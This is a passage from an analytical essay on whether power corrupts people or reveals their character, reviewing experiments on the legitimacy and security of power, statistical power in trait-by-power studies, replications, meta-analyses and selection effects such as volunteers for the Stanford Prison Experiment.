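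In the first study, participants in the powerful group endorsed a socialised view of power (5.08 out of 7) more than a personalised one (4.19). Those in the powerless group endorsed both about equally (4.46 and 4.52). Feeling powerful therefore made people describe power in nobler terms, the opposite of what a simple corruption account would predict.

The researchers call this a "prosocial gloss", because other studies have found that powerful people often behave selfishly. They did not measure behaviour, so they cannot say whether the people who described power most nobly were the ones who misused it. A simpler possibility is that people who have just pictured themselves in charge want to think well of themselves, a motive that people who pictured someone else in charge lack. The researchers acknowledge that this bias may have played a part.

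The researchers propose that powerless people take a less favourable view of power because they see the powerful as entitled, that is, as believing they deserve more than others. The second study modestly supports this. Powerless participants rated powerful people as more entitled (5.60) than powerful participants did (5.34). The researchers report the same finding in the third study, but the averages they give show the opposite, with 4.82 for the powerless group and 5.65 for the powerful group. Either the averages or the description must be wrong.

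These results seem to conflict with De Wit's finding that people with power behave as though they see it as opportunity unless something prompts them to think of responsibility. Both could be true if what people say power is for differs from what they have in mind when they use it. A manager may sincerely believe that leaders should serve their staff and still not think about her staff when she sets a deadline. If so, leaders' stated views of power would poorly predict their conduct, but reminding them of their responsibilities just before a decision might improve it.

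### What it means that instructions can change a construal

Scheepers and colleagues made powerful people more or less selfish with a few words or a short task. They assigned the instructions at random, so fixed traits revealed by power can't explain the difference between the groups. Lasting corruption doesn't explain it either, because the people who behaved selfishly would probably have shared more given the other instructions.

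But people may also have a usual way of seeing their power, which they return to once the effect of the instructions fades. De Wit's survey of how leaders tend to see their power relies on this assumption. If someone brought that view to a job, it would work much like a disposition, but if she learned it in the job and kept it in later roles, it would be a lasting change.

The averages also don't show which people respond to the instructions. Reminding managers of their responsibilities might restrain selfish people and make little difference to caring ones, who think about their staff anyway. That would narrow the gap between them, and a well-designed role could partly make up for a badly chosen manager. Alternatively, caring people might take the reminder seriously while selfish people ignore it, which would widen the gap. Scholl and colleagues call for experiments that vary people's goals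 as well as how they understand power. If researchers also measured dispositions beforehand, they could find out whether a sense of responsibility restrains selfish people.

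## How legitimate and secure power differs from power that is undeserved or at risk

Power is legitimate when people see it as fairly obtained and deserved, and stable when the holder expects to keep it. A manager who got his job because his uncle owns the firm has as much authority as one who won hers in an open competition, but he may feel that he doesn't deserve it. Either of them may behave differently if a takeover puts the job in doubt. Legitimate power is often more stable, because people try harder to remove someone they think has no right to rule. But a hereditary king may be secure without having earned his position, and an elected minister may lose a deserved post overnight.

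### Power that the holder deserves

According to the approach-inhibition theory, power makes people pursue rewards more, a tendency called approach. In *Illegitimacy Moderates the Effects of Power on Approach* (2008), Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether undeserved power has the same effect. The powerful showed more approach than the powerless when power was legitimate, but when it was illegitimate, the powerless showed as much approach as the powerful, or more. The result was the same whether the researchers used memories, word cues or assigned roles.

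Approach, the tendency to pursue goals and rewards, can serve good or bad ends. Someone who doubts her right to an office may hesitate both to take advantage of it and to do anything useful with it.

In *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) argued that power normally brings a sense of entitlement, so powerful people feel free to set moral rules for others and bend those rules themselves. If the power is undeserved, both the entitlement and the hypocrisy should disappear.

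In one experiment, 105 Dutch students wrote about a time when they had power or lacked it. Some were told to choose a position they had felt entitled to, and others one they had not. The students then considered a person who needs a bike, cannot afford one and finds a stolen bike that the thief has abandoned. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean more acceptable, some rated how acceptable it would be to keep the bike themselves, and others rated how acceptable it would be for somebody else.

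| What the students recalled | Keeping the bike oneself | Somebody else keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Power they deserved | 6.90 | 5.09 |
| Power they did not deserve | 3.87 | 6.00 |
| A deserved lack of power | 4.38 | 4.69 |
| An undeserved lack of power | 4.29 | 5.07 |

Students who recalled deserved power were more lenient towards themselves than towards others, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Those who recalled undeserved power were clearly stricter with themselves than with others. Recalling undeserved power reversed the hypocrisy that the researchers had expected it to remove.

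Students with deserved power were about as tolerant of somebody else keeping the bike as the powerless students were, but they differed in how much they allowed themselves. Because each student rated only one version of the question, the experiment compares groups and can't show that any individual held a double standard.

The averages are also uncertain because each comes from only about 13 students. None of the students had power in the laboratory, and recalling an undeserved privilege may make people feel guilty, which would make them strict with themselves whether or not they had power. The researchers controlled for how happy or sad the students felt, but did not ask about guilt. The only experiment in the paper that measured conduct did not vary legitimacy. In it, students who had recalled having power claimed more lottery tickets from a private dice roll than students who had recalled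 lacking it.

If the result is right, choosing rulers fairly may not keep them honest. The result also seems to conflict with De Cremer and Van Dijk's finding that elected leaders kept less for themselves than appointed ones. Perhaps the source of the legitimacy matters. A leader who thinks she earned her position may feel entitled to more, while one who thinks her followers gave it to her may feel obligated to them.

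### Whether the hypocrisy paper can be trusted

Diederik Stapel, the paper's second author, fabricated data on a large scale. The University of Groningen (2012) reported that three committees had established fraud in 55 of his publications and found signs of it in 11 older ones.

The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees examined the hypocrisy paper but did not mark it as fraudulent in their joint final report. They did mark another paper by Lammers and Stapel as fraudulent, about racist bias in legal decisions, for which Stapel had supposedly collected data from judges.

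Joris Lammers, the first author, defended his work when the scandal broke. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) quotes his university web page, where he stated that he had gathered or personally overseen all the data reported there and had left out one article he was unsure of. Univers identified the missing article, but the committee later found fraud in a different one, so his statement doesn't establish which papers were sound. Lammers also told *Nature*, in a news report that *Scientific American* republished, that he had worked independently of Stapel and collected all the data for his doctorate himself. The investigators reported that his dissertation was not under suspicion.

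The inquiry did not find fraud in this paper, but that does not confirm that the data are genuine. Two of the paper's statistical tests also imply samples of 72 and 74 students where the text gives 88 and 42. These may be slips, and they are not in the experiment on legitimacy. Still, the claim that deserved power makes people hypocritical needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it. The 2008 experiments on approach, in which Stapel had no part, are better evidence that legitimacy matters, but they offer much less evidence about morality.

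### Leaders who could lose their position

There is more evidence on stability, and it is much closer to real conduct. *The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on leaders who had to choose between helping their group and protecting their own position. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes these experiments in detail, along with several later ones.

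The researchers measured two motives by questionnaire. People high in dominance motivation want authority and control, and agree with items such as "I like to give orders and get things going." People high in prestige motivation want others to respect and admire them. Many people want both (the two scores correlated at about 0.30 to 0.65 across the studies), so the researchers estimated the effect of each motive while holding the other constant.

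The researchers then assigned participants to one of three conditions. Secure leaders could direct the group, evaluate its members and decide their pay, and nobody could take the role away. Insecure leaders had the same authority, but the researchers told them that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In the third condition, everyone had equal authority and pay.

In one experiment, the researchers mentioned that one member of the group was especially good at the puzzle they were about to build. The leader could make that person the director (who gives instructions), a builder, or the timer (who holds a stopwatch). Leaders who were high in dominance motivation and whose positions were insecure tended to make that person the timer. In another experiment, too many people had supposedly turned up, and the leader helped decide whether to send home a highly skilled member or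 an inept one. Such leaders tended to send the skilled one home.

In a third experiment, leaders received clues that would help their group with its task and could share as many as they liked. Leaders who had a strong desire for dominance and whose position was insecure kept most of the best clues to themselves.

In all three experiments, this behaviour disappeared when the leader's position was secure. It was also absent when everyone had equal authority, and among insecure leaders with little desire for dominance. Leaders high in prestige motivation did the opposite, giving the able member an influential role and sharing the clues freely, even when they might have lost their position by doing so.

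In later experiments, insecure leaders who wanted dominance used subtler tactics. They limited how many messages a talented member could exchange with the others, or put that person in a room alone. They also paired talented members with people unlikely to get on with them. Maner and Case compare these leaders to alpha chimpanzees, which charge at lower-ranking males caught grooming each other, before the two can form an alliance.

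Some of these choices are stronger evidence of misconduct than others. The leaders who isolated a talented member had heard that the group would do better working together, so they knowingly gave up some of its performance. But in an experiment that let leaders restrict the group's conversation to the task, the researchers had described that option as no less effective than a friendlier one, so the group lost only companionship. And the skilled member whom a leader sent home still got credit for taking part.

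### When a rival group appears

When Maner and Mead had groups compete against another group, the self-interested behaviour disappeared, even among insecure leaders who wanted dominance. In a later series of experiments, such competition also eliminated a different tactic, in which these leaders stayed physically close to a talented member to keep an eye on them.

The rival group probably turned the able member from the main threat to the leader's position into an asset, since a leader gains little from staying in charge of a group that loses. If so, a party leader who sidelines gifted colleagues between elections may promote them during the campaign even though she wants power just as much. The experiments measured how leaders treated their own members, so they don't show how leaders would have treated the rivals.

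### How insecurity changes risk-taking

Insecure power also affects how much risk people take. *Something to lose and nothing to gain* (Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2011) reports four studies in which people with unstable power took more risks than people with stable power. Among people without power, those stuck at the bottom took more risks than those who might rise. The researchers attribute the pattern to stress.

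An experimenter who gave people secure power would therefore conclude that power makes them cautious, while one who gave them insecure power would conclude that it makes them reckless. Earlier researchers who didn't tell participants how long their power would last left them to guess, and different guesses could explain some of the disagreement between the studies.

A leader who takes risks usually endangers other people's interests as well as her own. A prime minister who fears a challenge may call a snap referendum that she would not have considered with a safe majority.

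Wisse and colleagues (2019) linked leaders' fear of losing power to self-serving behaviour, especially where the leaders saw their workplace as competitive. This is compatible with the effect of a rival group, because competition within an organisation makes able colleagues a threat to the leader, while competition with another group gives the leader a reason to want them.

### What a secure leader's conduct reveals

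Maner and Case conclude, contrary to Acton, that unstable power may be more likely to corrupt than absolute power. Their results also pose a problem for the view that power brings out character. If power reveals people by freeing them from fear, secure leaders should have shown their dispositions most clearly, since they had the same authority as less secure ones and less to be afraid of. Yet among secure leaders, the desire for dominance made no visible difference.

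Suppose a leader has ten clues and shares S of them. Let D be 1 if she has a strong desire for dominance and 0 if she has little, and let T be 1 if she could lose her position and 0 if she is secure.

S = a0 + a1D + a2T + a3(D×T)

If all secure leaders share 8 clues, and a threat reduces this to 3 only for leaders with a strong desire for dominance, then a0 is 8, a1 and a2 are zero, and a3 is −5. A board that watches its leaders only when they are secure can estimate a0 and a1. It will find that dominance-minded leaders share as much as everyone else, but it will learn nothing about a3, however many years it watches.

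A secure ruler's good conduct does not show how he would act when challenged, and a leader who hoards information while trying to keep her job might be generous once she is safe.

Defenders of the amplification claim can answer that the disposition was already there, but conditional. A person may have a lasting tendency to protect her rank when somebody threatens it, just as a brave person shows courage only when there is danger. This reply is fair, and it is not circular here because Maner and Mead measured the motive and manipulated the threat. But it makes "power reveals character" less useful as advice to promote people and watch them, because the watching works only if something puts their power at risk.

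Secure leaders also had little reason to misbehave in these experiments, because hiding clues was a way of keeping a position and theirs was already safe. But security doesn't remove the opportunity to profit from power. In Bendahan's game, leaders ran no risk of being replaced, and many still took money at their followers' expense. Rus points out in *The Dark Side of Leadership* that leaders often control scarce resources that their group needs for its common goals, and that some use this control to enrich themselves.

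### Fear, dominance and doubt about deserving

An insecure leader might behave badly for at least three reasons. She may be protecting something valuable, as almost anyone would. She may have wanted to dominate people all along. Or she may feel that she doesn't deserve her position, and treat able subordinates badly because they remind her of it. For each explanation, the table shows which leaders would misbehave if it were the only true one.

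| The leader's position | Self-protection | Wish to dominate | Sense of not deserving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved and secure | Nobody | Dominance-minded leaders | Nobody |
| Deserved but at risk | Everybody | Dominance-minded leaders | Nobody |
| Undeserved but secure | Nobody | Dominance-minded leaders | Everybody |
| Undeserved and at risk | Everybody | Dominance-minded leaders | Everybody |

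In Maner and Mead's experiments, leaders sidelined others only when they both wanted dominance and were insecure in their position. This counts against either self-protection or the wish to dominate as a complete explanation. Self-protection may explain more of the risk-taking, which Jordan and colleagues predicted from power and stability alone.

The possibility that leaders doubted they deserved their role is harder to rule out. The researchers told leaders in the insecure position that roles might change depending on performance, which could easily suggest that they had yet to earn theirs. In one of the later experiments, leaders rated how worried they were that a skilled partner would outperform them. The more worried they were, the closer they sat to the partner. Dominance-minded leaders in an insecure position put their chair about 5 inches from the partner's, compared with about 25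 inches when both had equal authority. Maner and Case take the worry as a sign that the leaders felt threatened, but a leader with this worry may fear for her position or doubt that she is good enough for it.

In the hypocrisy experiment, which separated legitimacy from power, a sense of not deserving power made people stricter with themselves. If that result holds up, people's doubts about whether they deserve power should in theory restrain misconduct, but they might not restrain the people who most need it. Maner and Case suggest that people motivated by dominance care little whether others granted their authority freely and justly.

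Filling in all four rows of the table would require an experiment that varies both legitimacy and stability, and none of these did. Researchers could measure dominance motivation, give some leaders the role for a high test score and others through an obvious marking mistake, and then tell half of each group that they might lose it. If dominance-motivated leaders who know they got the role by mistake still share their clues when their position is secure, then having undeserved power is not enough to make them hide those clues.

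### Security without accountability

A leader whom nobody can remove has less reason to answer to anybody, which is an argument against giving leaders as much security as possible. Elections, boards and no-confidence votes all make power less stable, and they exist partly to punish misconduct.

In Maner and Mead's experiments, leaders risked losing power to a more able colleague, not for behaving badly. Maner and Mead did not tell them how roles would be reassigned or who would decide, so hiding clues carried no stated penalty. If the followers had voted at the end on whether the leader had treated them fairly, the same dominance-minded people might have shared everything. Power is unstable in both cases, but the leader's incentives are nearly opposite.

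The effect of power also depends on what a leader is accountable for. Pitesa and Thau (2013) studied decisions in which people could profit from risks that others would bear. Power made these decisions more self-serving, but less so when people were accountable for how they made them. Accountability for the results alone did not protect others in the same way. A possible explanation is that a lucky outcome can excuse a reckless decision, whereas someone who has to explain her reasoning must at least think of reasons that other people would accept.

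Organisations can therefore give officials some protection from ambitious rivals while still controlling how they behave. An official with a fixed term, for instance, may have little to fear from a talented deputy during that term, and the organisation can still require her to publish the reasons for her decisions and remove her for abuse. But the protection weakens as the term nears its end, and if Maner and Mead are right, a dominance-minded official who hopes for another term will then start to see her deputy as a threat.

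## Whether the experiments on traits and power are strong enough to trust

Sturm and Antonakis think that individual differences may determine whether power has good or bad results. The best evidence is a handful of small experiments: Chen's with hidden words and the professor's chair, Guinote and colleagues' with five tokens, and the shared-pool experiment in *Does power corrupt or enable?*. Each depends on an interaction between trait and power, and interactions are often much harder to measure than simple effects.

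### Why interactions need large samples

Suppose a researcher compares n kind people who have power with n kind people who don't. If the standard deviation of individual results is s (roughly, how far a typical person is from the average), each group's average has a variance of s²/n. The difference between two averages includes the error in both, so its variance is 2s²/n. The interaction is the effect of power on kind people minus its effect on selfish people. It combines four averages, so with n people in each group its variance is 4s²/n.

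A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold if the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. The table shows how many participants a study needs to reach that level if power changes giving by half a standard deviation in at least one group.

| What power does | Difference to detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
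| Shifts giving in the only group tested | 0.5s | about 125 |
| Raises giving in one group and lowers it equally in the other | 1.0s | about 125 |
| Shifts giving in one group and not in the other | 0.5s | about 500 |
| Shifts giving twice as much in one group as in the other | 0.25s | about 2,000 |

A full crossover, in which power makes selfish people worse and kind people better by the same amount, takes no more people to detect than a simple effect. But if power makes selfish people worse and leaves kind people as they were, detecting the difference takes four times as many people. Small experiments will tend to miss this second pattern even if it is more common.

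Showing that kind people improved is harder still. With 125 people, a researcher has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the interaction, but only about an even chance of detecting the improvement among kind people. There is about a one in four chance of showing both that kind people improved and that selfish people got worse.

### How large the effects had to be

An experiment that splits N people evenly between four cells has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a crossover if each group moves by about 5.6/√N standard deviations. If only one group moves, it has to move twice as far for the same chance of detection.

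| Experiment | People analysed | Shift needed if both groups move | Shift needed if one group moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal orientation, hidden words | 25 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Communal orientation, professor's chair | 97 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Moral identity, shared pool | 102 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

(The shared pool experiment used graded scores for moral identity, which is somewhat more efficient than two groups, so its figures are slightly too high.)

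A shift of 1.1 standard deviations is very large. It would move the average communal person past about 86 per cent of communal people without power, and Chen and colleagues' hidden-word puzzle would have had to produce it. If the true shift was 0.4 standard deviations, their first study had roughly a one in six chance of detecting it. Any significant result would also have overestimated the shift at least twofold, because a smaller estimate could not have reached significance with 25 people.

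Chen and colleagues excluded nine of their 34 participants, leaving the 25. There can be good reasons to exclude people, but with about six in each cell, each exclusion can noticeably affect the result. A p-value of .04 means that a result at least as large as the one observed would occur 4 per cent of the time if there were no effect. In an experiment of this size, adding back one person whose answer was two standard deviations from their group's average, in the direction that weakens the effect, would raise a p-value of .04 to about .08.

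Chen and colleagues also selected people with extreme scores on the trait. This is a sensible way to make a small experiment more sensitive, but it exaggerates how much the trait matters among people in general. For example, people from the top and bottom quarters of a normally distributed trait differ by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while two people picked at random differ by about 1.1. Most managers score somewhere in the middle, so the experiments provide little evidence about them.

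The p-values for these two studies were .04 and .03. If experimenters have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, about one in nine of their significant p-values will fall between .025 and .05, compared with half if there is no effect. Two p-values are too few to prove anything, but these look more like results that barely reached significance than results from a large effect or an adequate sample.

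### Checking the numbers behind the five tokens

The accepted manuscript by Guinote and colleagues contains some slips. In the first experiment, the four groups of students add up to 66, but the stated total is 64. In the second and third, the degrees of freedom are wrong. They should equal the number of people minus the number of averages being estimated, which is 26 for 30 people in four groups and 78 for 86 people in eight groups. The manuscript gives 29 and 85, which is the number of people minus one.

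These errors look clerical. The main effect sizes in the manuscript match the correct figures of 26 and 78, so someone probably copied the wrong line from the statistical output, and the correction hardly changes the p-values. (The manuscript also calls Lord Acton a former president of the United States.)

The small sample is a more serious problem. If the follow-up tests in the token experiment contain the same slip, as the effect sizes suggest, 51 students unscrambled neutral sentences and only 35 got words that opposed their disposition. The effects of power on pro-social and pro-self students differed by 2.5 tokens after the neutral sentences and did not differ after the opposing words. But with 35 students, the margin of error is about 1.9 tokens either way, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a difference half as large as the one after the neutral sentences.

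Guinote's theory also predicts that the crossover will vanish when the cue changes. Testing this means comparing two interactions, which doubles the variance again, to 8s²/n. With 86 students, she had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference only if power moved each group by about 1.2 standard deviations after the neutral sentences. The shift she observed was about 0.9, which is very large for such a mild form of power.

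Guinote and colleagues also split students into two groups at the average score, so a student just above the average counts the same as the most selfish student. This discards about a third of the information if the trait is normally distributed, so analyzing the full scores could have given more precise results with the same students.

The token experiment also had no neutral comparison group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies and found that 64 per cent had the same design. Researchers who used it often credited the difference between high- and low-power groups to having power, although the design can't show that. Adding a neutral group solves the problem, but an experiment with two kinds of people then needs six groups instead of four.

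### What a replication can settle

Researchers rarely repeat experiments on power exactly, and when they do, they may still disagree about the result. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* (Mayiwar and Lai, 2019) repeated an experiment by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel. That experiment concerned two forms of power, not a trait, but a replication of Chen's or Guinote's work might lead to a similar dispute over the result.

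The original experiment, with 113 participants, compared having influence over others with being free from others' influence. The two had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on approach. Mayiwar and Lai repeated the experiment with 295 people and did not find the effects on approach. People with influence over others again stereotyped less than people who were free from influence, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the effects were considerably smaller than in the original.

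*Social and Personal Power*, a reply from the original team, concluded that these results largely supported the first experiment, because the two forms of power had again led to different levels of stereotyping and similar levels of approach. The reply attributed the weaker stereotyping results to an unreliable measure, and the missing effects on approach to a change in the instructions. It added that the data were compatible with medium-sized effects.

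That last point is hard to dismiss. If the three groups were equal, each had about 98 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two of them was about 0.28 standard deviations. An estimate of 0.25 would be compatible with almost no effect and with a medium one (by convention, 0.5), so both sides could cite the same result as support. The argument about instructions is weaker, unless the original researchers can identify which wording matters and demonstrate its effect in a new experiment. Otherwise they could explain away any failed replication, since no replication is identical to the original.

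A replication of a trait effect with the same number of people would be even less conclusive. With 295 participants divided among four groups, the margin of error for the interaction between trait and power is almost half a standard deviation.

### Meta-analyses leave the traits out

There appears to be no large, preregistered test of whether communal orientation, moral identity or prosocial orientation changes how power affects people. Researchers preregister a study by publishing their predictions and planned analysis before they collect the data. Nor does any meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, appear to code these traits.

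*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found no significant effect of temporarily induced power on helping, sharing and similar behaviour. This is a problem for the claim that power makes people in general less generous. An average near zero is compatible with amplification, but also with these methods of inducing power having no effect.

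Zhu and colleagues tested ten possible moderators, including age, sex, culture and the method of inducing power, but no personality traits, so their meta-analysis can't show whether the effect of power depends on personality. For example, Joosten and colleagues designed their experiment to see whether moral identity and tiredness changed the effect of power, but the meta-analysis includes only the average effect, −0.04 standard deviations. That average could have been the same if power had made half of the students much kinder and the other half much meaner.

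The individual results range from about −2.2 to +1.9 standard deviations. Personality probably explains little of this spread, because most experimenters recruit a mixture of kind and selfish people, so amplification should largely cancel out within each experiment. Amplification would make experiments differ from one another only if some had recruited unusually kind or unusually selfish people.

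Power seemed to make people more generous when others could see what they did (an effect of 0.75) but not when their behaviour was private (−0.37, not statistically significant). The first figure is based on only ten effects, and four of them seem to come from two experiments that Zhu and colleagues counted twice, once as a thesis and once as an article. In more than a dozen other rows of their data, the effect is negative but its confidence interval is entirely positive. If the intervals are right and the effects have the wrong sign, the true average is higher than the one they report.

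In *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior*, Zhang and Wei (2024) found across 132 samples that power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less. The moderator they examined was power distance, the extent to which people accept inequalities of power. They did not examine moral identity, so their results don't show whether the association is stronger among people whose moral identity is weak.

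More recent research has not filled the gap. *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) reports two studies, with 193 and 199 people, in which power was associated with more gratitude and gratitude with more generosity. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) compares power with status. Both papers examine average effects.

### How far to trust priming

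Several of the trait experiments also rely on priming. *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) tested a famous example. In the original research, people who had thought about professors did 13 per cent better on a trivia test than people who had thought about football hooligans. In the replication, 4,493 students at 23 laboratories spent five minutes imagining that they were either a professor or a hooligan. The two groups' scores differed by 0.14 per cent.

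This research is even more relevant because it also tested whether the effect depended on the person. Before the large replication, two of the original researchers and a colleague reran the experiment twice. Men did 9.3 and 7.6 per cent better after thinking about professors, while women showed practically no difference, so the effect seemed to depend on sex both times. The 23 laboratories recruited enough men and women to check this and found no such difference.

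The failed replication doesn't show that priming with power fails, since nobody in it thought about power. But its method closely resembles that of Guinote's first experiment, in which students described a typical working day as a managing director or an employee. The token experiment used scrambled sentences, as did an earlier study which reported that people walked more slowly after seeing words about old age. Other researchers failed to replicate that study too.

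Asking people to remember having power may work better, because the memory is their own. However, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effect depends on how easily people recall the memory. Differences in ease of recall could hide a trait effect or create the appearance of one. For example, if people with a strong moral identity found it easier to recall using power, an experimenter might wrongly attribute the resulting difference to their values. Defenders of the method could also use ease of recall to explain a failed replication, unless the researchers measured it at the time.

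### Several laboratories, several traits

Defenders of the trait experiments can reasonably say that the studies should be judged together. Different laboratories found that dispositions mattered more among people with power. They measured different traits and gave people power through word tasks, seating, memories of having power and a say in decisions. Some also studied employees in real jobs. If power had no effect on how much dispositions matter, these results would be very unlikely to agree by chance.

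Some researchers have probably measured a trait, found that it made no difference and not published the result, but nobody knows how many. The variety of traits makes the problem worse, because it gives researchers more chances of a false positive. Someone who tests five unrelated traits, none of which matters, has a 23 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. A later experiment that finds no effect for a different trait leaves the earlier result unchallenged, because it doesn't test the same claim.

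Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between published and unpublished results, which is mildly reassuring about average effects but less so about interactions between traits and power. A journal might publish an average effect in either direction, as a sign that power corrupts or that it ennobles. But an experiment designed to show that moral people use power better has failed if it finds no interaction, so it may be less likely to be published.

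The research on professors and hooligans also had many published positive results. O'Donnell and colleagues mention an analysis of 16 published studies which concluded, from the pattern of their p-values, that they contained real evidence. The large replication, with thousands of participants, still found no effect. Several small positive studies are better evidence than one, but in this case they predicted the larger study's result poorly.

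The same arithmetic also weakens evidence against amplification. Bendahan did not find that honesty protected leaders, but that result was imprecise too, so it doesn't refute the view that character matters. The idea that power's effects depend on a person's traits is a reasonable hypothesis with some support so far, and its least secure part is the claim that power makes good people better.

The workplace studies avoid the artificiality of the laboratory, but their samples are no larger. Joosten and colleagues studied 94 pairs of coworkers. A sample of that size gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting the interaction between power, moral identity and tiredness only if the interaction alone explained at least about 9 per cent of the variation in helpfulness.

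They also relied on employees' own reports of how much power they had. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 261 effects from 154 papers and found that feeling powerful explained behaviour better than having power. Having power reduced inhibition by making people feel powerful, but otherwise increased it. Surveys of employees who feel powerful may therefore be a poor guide to how people behave when put in charge.

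## Whether holding real power alters people over time

A laboratory session is too short to show whether power changes a person permanently, and so are the ten workdays for which Foulk followed managers. The gradual change that Kipnis described would take months or years. To observe it, researchers have to study people who were promoted or won elections.

Without random assignment, it is hard to tell why someone with real power behaves badly. Suppose a head teacher bullies her staff. She may have bullied colleagues before she was promoted, in which case the school selected a bully. She may always have wanted to bully people but held back until nobody could stop her, so that power revealed the wish. Or she may have been a patient teacher with no such wish until ten years of giving orders changed her. Staff who first meet her as head can't tell which of these happened. An old colleague can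 rule out the first explanation but will struggle to choose between the other two, because a wish that someone never acts on is hard to observe.

### How selection can look like corruption

A hypothetical firm has 500 caring and 500 selfish employees. As in the earlier example, a caring person gives away 5 tokens and a selfish person gives 3, but this time power has no effect on either of them. Selfish people push harder for promotion and are three times as likely to get it. The firm promotes 100 people to manager, then ten of those managers to director, with selfish managers again three times as likely to be promoted.

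| Level | Caring people | Selfish people | Average tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employees | 475 | 425 | 4.1 |
| Managers | 24 | 66 | 3.5 |
| Directors | 1 | 9 | 3.2 |

Nobody in the firm has changed, even though people at each higher level give less, as Acton would have expected. The ten directors give 3.2 tokens on average, and they would have given the same average when they joined.

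Selection can also hide corruption. If the firm favoured caring people by three to one, its 100 new managers would give 4.5 tokens on average before they took up their posts. If power then made each of them give half a token less, they would give about as much as everybody else.

### Who volunteers for a prison

The most famous claim that a powerful role can transform ordinary people comes from the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971. Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues advertised for male students to join "a psychological study of prison life". They chose the 24 who seemed most stable from the 75 who responded, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. They stopped the study after six days instead of the planned one to two weeks, because some guards had become sadistic. Zimbardo concluded that a powerful situation can lead good people to do evil things.

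In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, published as *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), Carnahan and McFarland investigated what kind of person answers such an advertisement. They placed a nearly identical one, offering $70 a day, in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, along with another that left out the words "of prison life". After they screened out men who reported, for example, a criminal record or repeated fights, 30 applicants remained for the prison study and 61 for the other.

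The prison volunteers were more aggressive than the volunteers for the ordinary study (3.20 against 2.52 on a five-point scale), more narcissistic (3.67 against 3.29) and more in favour of some groups dominating others (2.57 against 2.04). They also scored higher on authoritarianism and Machiavellianism and lower on altruism and empathy. Using all seven traits, Carnahan and McFarland could correctly identify which advertisement had recruited 80 per cent of the men. Guessing the ordinary study every time would have been right for 67 per cent of them.

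The applicants might have exaggerated to seem suited to a prison. To check, the researchers asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if applying to one study or the other, and found no difference between the two groups on any of the traits.

Carnahan and McFarland never ran a prison, so nobody knows how their volunteers would have behaved as guards. Most of the applicants probably expected to be prisoners, so their study is only indirect evidence about who seeks power. Selection can't explain why the guards at Stanford behaved differently from the prisoners, since Zimbardo assigned the roles by lot, but it could explain why the guards behaved as badly as they did. If the advertisement attracted unusually aggressive men, power could have produced a lot of cruelty by amplifying the dispositions they already had. Zimbardo's students did score about 4.57 on a measure of authoritarianism,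 compared with an average of 3.78 in the group researchers used to develop it.

The experiment is also weaker evidence that power changes people because the guards' behaviour may have had more to do with following a leader than with having power. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel argue in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* that a role is unlikely to make people cruel unless leaders persuade them that cruelty serves a noble cause. In Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, they cite archive recordings of the experimenters' instructions as evidence that the guard role didn't produce the cruelty by itself.

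A real prison shows some sign of selection. Two ringleaders of the abuse at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, had asked to work in the part of the prison where it happened because they had worked in prisons at home, their commander testified.

### Whether disagreeable people rise

Somebody else usually decides whether a person who wants power gets it. McFarland and Carnahan (2009), in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, therefore separate self-selection from selection by others. Power may appeal most to people who see it as an opportunity, but an employer can still turn them down.

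In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested whether disagreeable people gain more power at work. Disagreeable people, in this research, tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. The researchers used personality questionnaires that students at American universities had filled in before starting their careers, and traced the same people about 14 years later. They measured power by people's influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. In a second study, coworkers also rated each person's influence.

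Disagreeable students had gained no more power than agreeable ones. Among the 457 people in the first study, someone who was one standard deviation more disagreeable had about 0.05 standard deviations more power (margin of error −0.04 to 0.14). Among the 214 people in the second study, the estimate was 0.02. Extraverted students did gain more power, by about 0.25 standard deviations in both studies.

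These figures limit how much selection there could have been. The top of the range in the first study was 0.14. If that was the true effect, and disagreeableness and power are both normally distributed, about 60 per cent of the most powerful tenth would come from the more disagreeable half of the group. The best estimate, 0.05, implies about 53 per cent. In the imaginary firm, 75 per cent of the people promoted were selfish. Ordinary careers therefore seem to favour selfish people much less than the example assumed, if they favour them at all.

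Anderson and colleagues think disagreeable people gain about as much power by intimidating others as they lose by being less helpful. Coworkers and participants reported that disagreeable people intimidated others more and helped them less, and both intimidation and helpfulness were associated with having power. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, so having power may have made some people more intimidating or more helpful, rather than the other way round.

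They also suggest that holding power may make people behave badly, but their own data offer little support for this. When they measured personality again at the end, disagreeableness still had no relationship with power. If gaining power over 14 years of working life had made people more disagreeable, the powerful should have been more disagreeable than others by then. But people described their own personalities, and a manager who has become callous may not notice or admit it.

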